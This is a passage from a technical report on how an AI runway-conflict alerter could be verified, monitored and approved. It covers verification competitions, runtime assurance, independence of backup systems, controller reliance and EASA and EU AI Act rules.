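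The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the 3,373 checks in the main track, meaning that it either proved the property or found a counterexample. On a set of traffic-sign networks, the best program settled 36 of 45 checks, all by finding counterexamples.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has nearly 2,000 times as many as the transformers, but the programs settled all of its checks. A check is easier if most units stay either on or off for all the allowed changes to the input. Transformers are also harder to check because they contain operations that don't divide neatly into an "on" and an "off" case.

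Verification programs can contain errors. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner was among them, with one such answer. The doubtful result in the table comes from ACT, which returned "proved" for all 200 transformer checks, when no other program did so for more than 123. The organisers did not penalise ACT for this, but that set contains few properties known to be false, so a false proof would usually go undetected. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other sets.

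The second-placed program, Vibecheck, gave no wrong answers. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, so an approver might hesitate to rely on it alone. Requiring the same result from two separately written programs would be a sensible precaution. Requiring a program to write out each proof in a form that a much simpler program can check would be better, and the organisers hope to do this eventually.

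### Small changes to a camera image

Engineers can give a range for each of the five inputs to an ACAS Xu network, but nobody can list every combination of pixel values that shows a truck. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty with aircraft taxiing, where engineers would have to define every image that looks like a runway.

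One way around this is to start with an image whose correct answer is known, and prove that the network gives the same answer for every image close to it. "Close" usually means no pixel changes by more than a small amount. In the transformer checks, the limit was 1/255 of the brightness range, which is the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

Proving that a network's answers are stable can be hard even for small changes. One set in the 2026 competition uses networks that researchers trained to make such proofs easier. One of them classified 84% of a set of small photographs correctly, but its correct answer was provably stable under changes of up to 2/255 for only 66% of the photographs. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57% correctly, and its correct answer was provably stable under those changes for 35%.

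Like the altered recordings in robustness tests, these images stay close to the original, so the proofs don't cover snow on a truck or a second truck beside it. Another set in the competition covers camera movement, and the best programs settled 99 of its 100 checks. But the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre, while a camera on an airport mast could sway by centimetres. An approver can accept these proofs as evidence about sensor noise, but needs other evidence for changes in the scene.

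### Generating the images

The other way around the problem is to use a *generative model*, a network that produces images. Researchers have tried this on TaxiNet, a taxiing network that uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far an aircraft is from the runway's centreline and how far its heading is off. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020).

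Katz, Corso and colleagues studied a version that steers a Cessna 208B along a runway at 5 metres per second in a flight simulator. They collected 10,000 images from a 200-metre stretch, with the aircraft up to 11 metres from the centreline and pointing up to 30 degrees away from it. They then trained a generator to produce an image from four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two that allowed for variations such as how much of a centreline dash was visible.

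The researchers connected the generator's output to TaxiNet's input, making a single network that takes four numbers instead of an image. This let them divide the positions and headings into cells and use closed-loop verification. They proved that, for every image the generator could produce, the aircraft would stay on the runway and move close to its centre within a few seconds.

Researchers made verification feasible by reducing 200 × 360 colour images to 8 × 16 grey ones, which cut each image from 216,000 numbers to 128, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024). They also replaced their original generator with a smaller network that imitated it. A runway's markings may still be recognisable at 128 pixels, but a distant truck probably would not be.

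The taxiing problem has since become much easier. In the 2026 competition, nine programs settled all 60 checks of a taxiing controller connected to an image generator. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tests newer image models on taxiing and emergency braking, and describes only braking as still unsolved.

Engineers can also leave images out of the calculation. They measure how often the network's estimates are wrong and work out the probability that a series of errors takes the aircraft off the runway. Consecutive images are not independent, so a network that is badly wrong about one might well be wrong about the next ones too. If 1 estimate in 100 were badly wrong and it took five in a row to cause an accident, treating the errors as independent would give a probability of 1 in 10 billion for any five estimates, which could be far too low.

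### Scenes the generator leaves out

A proof that uses a generator doesn't cover images the generator can't produce. Katz, Corso and colleagues assessed their generator by finding the closest image it could make to each training image. This measures how well the generator reproduces its training data, but it can't identify scenes missing from that data. For example, a generator trained only on pictures of single trucks might never produce a convoy, in which case the proof wouldn't cover convoys.

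The airport could estimate the share g of real conflicts that the generator covers, meaning that their images are close enough to generated ones for the proof to apply. If the proof rules out a miss in every covered conflict, the overall miss rate is at most 1 − g. To meet the target of 1 in 1,000 through the proof alone, the generator would have to cover 99.9% of conflicts. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes 2,995 real conflicts, all of them covered.

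That is as many as the airport would need to test the alerter directly, so the proof doesn't save any data the first time. It could save a lot of data later, because the 2,995 conflicts are evidence about the generator, not the alerter. As long as the airport's conditions don't change, each retrained version of the alerter would need a new proof but not a new set of conflicts. No published study has come close to doing this for a runway alerter, and a generator that covers 99.9% of conflicts may be as hard to build as a good alerter.

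### Choosing what to prove

In April 2023, EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA). Learning assurance is EASA's term for the planned activities that give confidence in a trained model. Collins also gave VNN-COMP a realistic aviation example, and cited ForMuLA in arguing that checking correctness and robustness is crucial to showing that a network has no unintended functions.

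The example consists of three networks that use sensor readings to estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Ladner and colleagues list three kinds of property for them:

- *Robustness*: the estimate stays stable when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- *Monotonicity*: the estimate moves in the expected direction when the inputs shift by 5% to 20%.
- *If-then*: when the inputs are within given ranges, the estimate is within an expected range.

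Seven programs settled all 62 checks in 2026. The properties held in 45 and failed in 17.

Engineers could write similar properties for the part of a runway alerter that works on tracks instead of images. For example, moving a truck closer to the centreline should never lower the alert score, and the system should always alert when a truck is on the runway and a landing jet is 20 seconds away. Each track is a few numbers, so current programs could probably prove or disprove these properties if the network were small. But the proof would assume the tracks are accurate, so it could not have prevented the missed alert at LaGuardia, where ASDE-X had no good track of the truck.

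Somebody also has to think of each property first, so a list of properties can have the same gaps as a list of hazards. Software can suggest some properties. In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat describes a NASA tool called Prophecy, which infers rules from a trained network and then tries to prove them. Each rule has the form "if the input meets these conditions, the output will be this". In related work, *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports safety proofs for 177 regions of ACAS Xu inputs. The proofs ruled out all wrong advice in 125 of these regions and only particular wrong advice in the other 52.

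An inferred rule describes what a network does, but a person still has to judge whether that behaviour is right. If an alerter had learned to ignore tightly packed vehicles, a tool like Prophecy might infer that rule and prove that the alerter follows it. An expert who knew about convoys would recognise the danger, but someone else might think the rule was a sensible way to avoid false alerts.

### Rounding errors in the running software

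Most proofs assume that a network's arithmetic is exact, but the computer that runs it rounds every result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a computer that works out 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right gets 0, because it can't store 100,000,001 exactly. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 1. Two computers that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different scores from the same network.

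The verification program also rounds its calculations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues had Reluplex check its accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 of its main calculation steps and correct the values if the error exceeded one in a million. They acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct proof. PyRAT's developers say their program accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

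The VNN-COMP organisers changed their rules in 2026 because of this problem. They now run each counterexample on a fixed version of the software, and put it in a separate category if its output misses the conditions for a violation by no more than 0.0001. They accept that borderline cases could still give different results on another system.

A safety margin solves most of the rounding problem. In the hand-worked example, the score was at least 0.6 and the threshold was 0.5, so rounding would matter only if the error reached 0.1. With a threshold of exactly 0.6, even the smallest error could suppress an alert. Engineers should prove that the score exceeds the threshold by more than the largest rounding error possible on the airport's computers. Compressing the network later or storing its parameters with fewer digits may change the score by more than that margin, so engineers should then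 repeat the proof on the version that will run.

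## Adding independent protection against a miss

Tests, searches and proofs all leave some conditions unexamined. A second protection can still prevent a collision in a condition nobody foresaw, provided it doesn't fail in that condition too. Engineers then have to show that a runway alerter and its backup rarely miss the same conflicts, rather than list every way the alerter could miss one.

### A simple system that takes over

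*Runtime assurance* is a way to use an aircraft function that is too complex to verify fully in advance. Engineers pair the function with a simpler one they can verify, and a monitor switches to the simpler one when the complex one misbehaves. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) sets out the requirements. In their paper *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to the "simplex architecture", proposed for control systems in 1998.

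One of the standard's examples is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. A *safety monitor* tracks the aircraft's behaviour. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a switch passes control to a *recovery function*, which may fly less well but keeps the aircraft safe. As a further backup, the pilot can disengage the autopilot or take the controls.

The monitor has to act early enough for the recovery to work. Suppose a drone must stay inside a boundary. If it flies at speed v, the monitor and switch take time τ to react, and the recovery function brakes at a rate a, the monitor must trigger at a distance from the boundary of at least

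vτ + v²/2a.

At 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 50 metres, with 10 metres covered during the reaction time and 40 metres while braking.

Nagarajan and colleagues say that wherever the complex function operates, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. Where either capability is missing, engineers must add it or prohibit operation. The monitor, switch and recovery function also need the assurance level required for the complex function's job, which is easier to achieve because they are simpler. ASTM expects developers to be able to upgrade the complex function after approval with few changes to the approval. This would help with a model that developers retrain every year, because the evidence for the protective parts would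 still apply.

### Why silence is hard to monitor

ASTM wrote the standard for drones but says it may also apply to ground systems. A runway alerter has trouble meeting both conditions. The drone's monitor only has to compare a position with a boundary, without knowing the best route. The alerter is silent for nearly all of the example airport's 400,000 movements a year, and its silence is almost always correct. To recognise the few times it should have alerted, a monitor would have to detect the conflicts itself, which would make it a second alerter.

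The safe fallback is also less obvious for an alerter than for a drone, which can stop or land. If the alerter sounded whenever its monitor's result was uncertain, controllers would soon ignore it. It could instead signal that it is unreliable, so that they know they have lost its protection. The tower could then hold all vehicles short of the runway until a controller had checked by eye that it was clear, though this would cause some delay.

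For this, the monitor only needs to detect that the alerter's information is poor. AVweb reported that the emergency vehicles at LaGuardia had stopped about 300 feet short of the line where traffic waits to enter the runway. A monitor that detected their radar tracks merging and separating there might have warned the tower before the controller cleared them to cross. But it might also give the same warning every time trucks gather near a runway, so an airport would have to measure how often that happens.

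### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Another sign of trouble is an input unlike the ones a model learned from. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing:

- An operating-conditions monitor rejects an image if the aircraft's position or attitude is outside the range specified for a landing.
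- An input monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, number of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are). It rejects the image if any of these is more extreme than in nearly all the training images.
- An internal monitor looks at the numbers in the network's last layer before the output. The researchers recorded these numbers for correct detections in training, grouped them and drew a box around each group. The monitor rejects a detection whose numbers fall outside every box.

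The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network was counted as correct only if its outline of the runway closely matched the true one. The table gives each result as a share of all the images.

| Monitors in use | Wrong outputs rejected | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
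| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The monitors caught mostly different errors, so using all three helped. But they still missed slightly more than half of the errors and rejected 39% of the correct outputs. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these still reject too many correct outputs for safety-critical use.

The researchers also altered the images. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of them, and the input monitor rejected every image. With a medium "frosted" blur, the network was wrong on 38.6%, but the input monitor rejected only about a sixth of those. So a detector's success on one kind of unfamiliar input is a poor guide to its success on another.

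In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) check a landing network's internal features more selectively. They split its internal values into 512 recurring patterns and pick out those that appear about equally often in images from two simulators and two satellite services. These patterns are more likely to represent runway edges and markings than the style of one image source. A simple classifier then uses 34 of the 512 patterns, most of them from this group, to decide whether the network has found enough of a runway for its output to be usable.

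The classifier's AUROC was 0.96, which means that, given one random image with a runway and one without, it ranks them correctly 96% of the time. The miss rate is a separate figure that depends on where engineers set the threshold. If the scores of the two groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejected 1% of the usable images would accept about 44% of the unusable ones. The test was also fairly easy, because the unusable images were crops with all four runway corners outside the frame. The test doesn't show whether the classifier would notice a runway that the network had located wrongly.

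These results are for landing, and a detector for a runway alerter might do better or worse. It would still miss some cases, possibly the same ones the alerter misses. For example, if radar merges seven trucks into two ordinary-looking targets, neither the alerter nor the detector receives anything unusual.

### Two alerters and the misses they share

Suppose the airport installs two alerters, each of which misses 1 conflict in 100, and the tower hears an alert if either one gives it. If they fail independently, both miss the same conflict in

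1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10,000,

which is ten times better than the target of 1 in 1,000. The evidence would be cheap too. Showing that one alerter misses no more than 1 in 100 takes 299 conflicts without a miss, which 35 airports would collect in about five months.

Now suppose a tenth of each alerter's misses come from a cause that affects both. If m is the miss rate of each and β the share of misses with a common cause, both miss in

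βm + ((1 − β)m)² = 0.001 + 0.000081,

or about 1 in 900, so the pair fails the target. Almost all of this is the common-cause term, and a third alerter with the same weakness would barely reduce it.

Alerters can also miss the same conflict even when they share no parts and no errors, because some conflicts are harder to detect than others. Suppose 1 conflict in 20 happens in fog, and each alerter misses a fifth of those and none of the others. Each still misses 1 in 100 overall. Even if their failures in fog are independent of each other, they both miss the same conflict in 1/20 × 1/5 × 1/5 of cases, or 1 in 500. If their failures were independent across all conflicts, that would be 1 in 10,000.

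The second alerter also adds false alerts. If each gives 40 a year and these rarely coincide, controllers get about 80 false alerts and 20 real ones a year. The airport could remove most of the false ones by requiring both alerters to agree, but it would then miss nearly 1 conflict in 50.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and each had to pass 200 tests to be accepted.

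The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same mistake, and others had made different mistakes on the same difficult part of the problem.

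A second version was still useful. The published counts work out to about 700 failures per million inputs for an average program, and about 13 per million on which both programs in an average pair failed. The pair's rate is some 50 times lower than a single program's, but more than 30 times higher than it would be if the failures were independent. The programs were small and the programmers were students, so these ratios won't carry over to a runway alerter. But the result shows that programs can't be assumed to fail independently just because different people wrote them.

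### Testing for independence

An airport with two alerters should first check what they physically share. Engineers can list every sensor, power supply, clock, network link and airport map that each alerter uses, then disable or degrade each item in a test and see whether both alerters stop working. A camera and a radar are a good pair because fog affects the camera much more than the radar, while closely spaced trucks affect the radar much more than the camera. The pair should have trouble mainly with a convoy in fog, though fog and convoys may coincide more often than by chance if fog also causes the emergencies that convoys respond to.

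The training data needs the same check. Two models from different companies could both have been trained on labels from an old system's alert log, and so have learned to miss the hazards it missed. Separate teams should also do their own hazard analyses. If both teams start from a specification that doesn't mention convoys, both may overlook them.

None of these checks measures how many of the first alerter's misses the second also misses, but the airport can measure that share directly. Multiplying it by the first alerter's miss rate gives the pair's miss rate. For the pair to miss at most 1 in 1,000 conflicts when the first alerter misses 1 in 100, the second may miss at most 1 in 10 of the conflicts that the first missed. To show this with 95% confidence, the second must catch all of 29 such conflicts. At 35 airports, the first alerter would take about four years to miss 29 conflicts,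 nearly as long as it would take to collect the 2,995 conflicts needed to test the pair. Searching a simulator for the first alerter's misses would be much faster, but 29 misses caused by the same fault would count as only one example.

### What the protections at LaGuardia shared

The LaGuardia collision had several protections in its way.

| Protection | What it relied on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
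| ASDE-X alert | Tracks of both the jet and the truck | No alert |
| Runway entrance lights | A track of the jet | Stayed red until about three seconds before impact |
| Display in the truck | Positions of aircraft and vehicles | Could not warn of a collision |
| Controller | The view from the tower, the radio and the ASDE-X display | Cleared the truck to cross, then told it to stop |
| Truck's crew | Their own view, the lights and the radio | Drove past the red lights |
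| Jet's crew | Their own view and the radio | Tried to swerve just before impact |

The entrance lights and the ASDE-X alert used much of the same surveillance. Kuffner (2005) lists surface radar, multilateration and ADS-B as the sources for the lights, and all three also supply ASDE-X. The lights still worked because they depended only on detecting that a jet was about to use the runway, and the jet was easier to track than the truck. If the surveillance system had lost the jet, both protections would probably have failed. Engineers therefore need to compare which objects each protection must detect, as well as which sensors it uses.

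The FAA's *Runway Status Lights* calls the lights an "independent safety enhancement". They are independent of the controller, who doesn't operate them directly and may not be able to see them, so a mistaken clearance doesn't turn them off. They are not independent of the sensors, however. The lights do seem to help: FAA figures in AVweb's *FAA Completes Runway Status Lights Rollout* show 52% fewer runway incursions at airports that already had them. If that figure compares rates before and after installation, other safety measures may explain some of the reduction.

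The lights and the controller's stop call both depended on the truck's crew to respond. A red light is meant to override a clearance, but according to OPSGROUP, the FAA has warned that flight crews have ignored the lights several times. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the lights are also designed to go out two or three seconds before an aircraft reaches the crossing, so they offer no protection in those last seconds. An automatic warning in the jet's cockpit would not have depended on the truck's crew. A prompt warning might have been enough, because the jet was still about 130 feet up when the controller cleared the truck, and the JetBlue crew in Boston broke off their landing at about 30 feet.

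Associated Press (2026) reported that the United jet's emergency brought the convoy to the runway and also occupied the more senior of the two controllers. Because the same emergency created the hazard and weakened a protection against it, multiplying the probability of a convoy by the probability of a distracted controller would have badly underestimated the chance of both at once.

### The controller as backup

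F3269 allows a person to be the recovery function, and at the example airport people already resolve 19 conflicts in 20 on their own. But they might not do as well once they have an alerter to rely on. If q is the share of conflicts that people fail to resolve when the alerter is silent,

collisions per year = 20 × m × q.

With m at 1 in 1,000 and q at 1 in 20, the airport meets its goal of one collision in 1,000 years. If controllers come to treat the alerter's silence as a sign that the runway is clear, and q rises to 1 in 2, the airport has one collision every 100 years. That is still far better than one a year without the alerter, but to meet the goal with q at 1 in 2, the alerter would have to miss no more than 1 conflict in 10,000.

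Experiments suggest that q can rise. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers do several flying tasks at once while an automatic system monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. The volunteers noticed about a third of the system's misses when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. They weren't controllers, but Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, found a similar effect with experienced controllers, who were worse at detecting a particular conflict with an inaccurate conflict-detection aid than without the aid. A good runway alerter could encourage more reliance than either of these systems, because at 1 miss in 1,000 the example airport would have only one miss in 50 years, and most controllers would never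 see the alerter fail.

Evidence that controllers learn to ignore alerts is weaker. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 alerts at US centres that handle high-altitude traffic. Nearly half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but showed no sign of ignoring real ones or responding more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. These findings count against the worry that led Castaldo's colleagues to tone down the ASDE systems, although tower controllers have less time to check whether an alert is real.

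Controllers can also fail because they are too busy. An NTSB investigator said in a report carried by Rewind 94.3 that the controller in the Washington collision had felt "a little overwhelmed" with 10 aircraft 10 to 15 minutes before it happened. He then felt the traffic was manageable, but it increased again before the collision.

A controller can overrule only the alerts that sound, so having a human make every decision does not by itself protect against a missed one. A supplier may still offer this as an answer to concerns about missed hazards. At LaGuardia, people made all the decisions, including the clearance that put the truck in front of the jet. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It warned that people may trust a system's outputs too much or too little, and suggested that regulators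 ask whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

An approver should therefore ask for a measured value of q. The airport could have controllers who are used to the alerter work a normal shift in a simulator, with the alerter set to stay silent during a few conflicts, some of them in heavy traffic. If the controllers failed to resolve 10 of 40 such conflicts, the best estimate of q would be 1 in 4, and the alerter could be allowed to miss no more than 1 conflict in 5,000. The true value of q might be higher, because people in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

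## Taking the evidence to the regulator

A runway-conflict detector would do much the same job in a cockpit, in a control tower's computers or on a mast owned by the airport, but each would have a different approval route. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists runway incursion detection among the uses for aircraft, conflict detection among those for air traffic control, and debris detection among those for airports.

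### Who approves what

| Where the system sits | European Union | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| On an aircraft | EASA certifies it | The FAA certifies it | The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) certifies it |
| In the air traffic system | The provider assesses the change, and its authority decides whether to review it. Some equipment also needs an EASA certificate | The FAA assesses and approves changes to its own system | The provider assesses the change, and the CAA decides whether to review it |
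| Among the airport's own equipment | The national authority certifies the airport and oversees changes to it | The FAA certifies the airport and publishes specifications for some equipment | The CAA certifies or licenses the airport and oversees changes to it |

The invented alerter warns the tower, so it belongs in the middle row. In the EU, the air traffic provider would assess it under the 2017 regulation described earlier. Since 2023, EU law has also required an EASA certificate for new equipment that controllers use to separate aircraft or prevent collisions, and this probably applies to a runway alerter. The UK kept the 2017 regulation when it left the EU but did not adopt the 2023 rules.

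The rules for airport equipment are the least settled. EASA's plan for AI rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 sets of rules the agency intends to amend. The entry for safety-related airport equipment has no regulation number, which suggests those rules were still being written.

EASA told Asian and Pacific authorities in September 2026 that an organisation may not have to qualify an AI tool if someone fully and independently verifies its output. For example, if an airport uses a camera model to look for debris and inspectors still check the whole runway as often as before, they have a chance to find whatever the model missed. If the airport cuts inspections because it trusts the model, it should have the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. The runway alerter couldn't use this exemption, because controllers don't fully verify that there is no hazard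 when it gives no alert.

### EASA's levels of AI

EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority people give them. The definitions below combine EASA's own with the sub-levels described in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The runway versions are invented.

| Level | Role of the AI | Runway version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorts old track recordings |
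| 1A | Assists a person | Warns the controller of a conflict |
| 1B | Helps a person decide | Suggests cancelling the landing clearance |
| 2A and 2B | Acts automatically under human oversight, in cooperation or collaboration with a person | Turns stop lights red, and the controller can turn them off |
| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | Orders the jet to go around unless someone intervenes |
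| 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Orders the jet to go around |

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035. Most systems that reach a regulator soon will therefore be at Level 1, like the example alerter.

EASA bases how much assurance it demands on both a system's level and the harm its failure could do, because that harm can be serious even at a low level. An alerter at Level 1A has almost no authority, but a collision may follow if it misses a conflict.

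### The W-shaped process step by step

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and testing up the right. EASA adds a second V for machine learning, which makes a W. For the alerter, the steps are:

1. The developers write down what the model must do, including the miss rate and the 15-second warning, and define its operational design domain.
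2. They collect and label recordings, divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing, and check their quality.
3. They choose the type of model, the training software and the measures of performance.
4. They train the model and use the validation set to compare versions.
5. They test the trained model on recordings it has not seen, and check that small changes to the input don't upset it.
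6. They convert the model into software for the tower's computer.
7. They test the converted model on that computer and connect it to the rest of the system.
8. Someone independent checks that the data and the training met their requirements.
9. The developers test the complete function against the requirements from step 1.

The first five steps produce a trained model, and the rest show that the installed version still behaves like it. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that developers usually train a model on powerful computers and then run it on much smaller ones. Converting the model to run on the smaller computer can introduce faults. EASA expects developers to document each conversion and show that it did not make the model worse. If they later change the computer, they must work out which parts of the evidence to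 produce again.

EASA attaches numbered objectives to these steps, and two of the objectives are very hard to meet as written. Objective LM-04 asks for quantifiable generalisation bounds, but the simple theoretical bound calculated earlier was 330%, which is too loose to be useful. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine theory with extensive testing. For the alerter, a sealed test set would have to provide nearly all the evidence.

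Objectives DM-08 and LM-16 concern coverage of the operational design domain. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into small cells and checking the data in each. The alerter's ten conditions, with four values each, make 1,048,576 cells. Even if each of the 2,995 conflicts needed to test the target fell into a different cell, more than 99.7% of the cells would be empty. The developers would have to use larger cells or check a few conditions at a time, and then justify the gaps that this could hide.

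*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone cannot meet EASA's objectives, because no finite set of tests can certify correct behaviour for every input. This problem does not arise for the alerter, because its target is a miss rate, unless an approver reads "no safety gaps" as "no misses". An applicant should agree with the authority on what the phrase means before collecting data.

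EASA also requires two forms of explainability. Engineers and investigators need enough technical detail to trace a fault, while the controller needs something usable within seconds, such as a display of the two tracks that caused the alert. Neither form helps the controller when the alerter fails to raise an alert, because there is no output to explain.

### Europe's draft rules

These objectives are not yet law. EASA set them out in Issue 02 of its AI concept paper, published in March 2024, and stated that the document was not definitive guidance. The agency can still apply them to a project through special conditions, which are requirements written for a design that existing rules do not cover. The paper's worked examples are less helpful to applicants with airport systems, because they devote 26 pages to predicting how fast aircraft climb and descend and about one page to three airport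 uses, including debris detection.

EASA began turning this guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes the notice as the first part of a two-stage proposal, open for comment for three months. The notice contains general specifications for trustworthy AI, covering assurance, human factors and risk management. EASA told Halldale that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be, and bans safety-related systems from learning while in use. Developers would have to retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

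A second NPA is to link these general specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation. It matters more to the example airport because it should show what an air traffic provider has to submit and to whom. EASA's September 2026 list of recent work did not include the second NPA.

The list did include Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, released on 3 June 2026. According to EASA (2026), the issue adds guidance on Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. EASA took comments until 12 August and called it the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap.

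EASA proposes a change that could affect the alerter. According to a summary on a personal blog, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the required assurance level would drop by one step if a system clearly makes operations safer overall. An EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would not be available for the most catastrophic failures. A strict standard can keep a useful safety net out of service, and the proposal takes account of this. But the alerter's safety benefit would have to be measured, and it depends on how controllers behave once they have the alerter.

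The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and that "black box" systems, whose reasoning nobody can follow, are unsuitable for safety-critical work. The example alerter would meet the first requirement because it only warns. It might not meet the second, but a controller could better judge whether to rely on it from a measured miss rate than from a partial explanation of its parameters.

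### How the AI Act reaches aviation

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems on risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These requirements apply mostly indirectly to equipment regulated under aviation law. Article 108 of the Act amended the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take them into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. EASA prepares those rules, and NPA 2025-07 is its first response.

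A 2026 law known as the Digital Omnibus changed the Act in two relevant ways. First, it postponed parts of the Act. Parliament approved the delay in June by 423 votes to 57, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The high-risk rules for AI in regulated products now apply from August 2028.

The delay has little direct effect on the alerter, because its owner was never going to follow those rules directly. Until the new aviation rules exist, the owner follows current aviation law and any conditions the authority adds. The delay may still have an indirect effect. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worried that the industry standard for machine learning would not be ready in time for the rulemaking the Act requires. A later date for the Act could allow more time to finish the standard, but it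 could also delay the aviation rules.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* reproduces the second, less noticed change, which extends the duty in Article 108 to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. Two of the seven concern airports, which EASA's rulemaking plan had treated as outside Article 108. Future EU rules on an AI debris detector will therefore have to reflect the high-risk requirements if the detector counts as a safety component. The European Parliament's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the aviation amendments as minor, which is true for aircraft and air traffic systems because Article 108 already included both.

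### The industry standard and its ceiling

Regulators usually leave technical detail to industry standards. If an authority recognises a standard as a means of compliance, an applicant who follows it has an accepted way to meet the rule. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) predicts that authorities will recognise ARP6983/ED-324, the draft standard for machine learning from SAE International and EUROCAE, as a means of compliance.

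The August 2025 draft covers supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, and only if they do not change in service. It applies only up to DAL C for aircraft, and AL 3 or SWAL 2 for ground systems. It does not cover information security or human factors.

The standard and its worked examples have both been delayed. SAE International and EUROCAE received about 1,800 comments on the standard in a ballot that ended in April 2025, and planned to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the responsible working group, still listed it as a draft in late 2026, with a target of 31 December. The target for the worked examples has moved from the second quarter of 2026 to 30 June 2027. Even if both new targets are met, the first applicants will have the standard for six months without the examples.

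The alerter meets the first two limits if its developers train it on labelled recordings and freeze it before use. Whether it meets the third depends on the safety assessment. The FAA's baseline rating for losing an alert function is "Major", which corresponds to DAL C and falls just inside the limit. But under ED-153, a standard for ground software, the rating depends on both the worst effect of a failure and how likely the failure is to lead to it. The worst effect here is a collision, and at the example airport 1 miss in 20 leads to one. If the assessors call that "possible", the alerter needs about SWAL 2 and the standard that sets these limits applies. If they call it "very possible", the alerter needs SWAL 1 and that standard does not apply. If controllers come to rely on the alerter so much that they fail to resolve half of the conflicts it misses, SWAL 2 would be hard to defend.

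This gives a supplier a reason to play down the effect of a miss, so an approver should compare the safety assessment with the sales material. If the supplier tells the airport that the alerter will prevent a collision every year, it can't also tell the regulator that a failure would have little effect.

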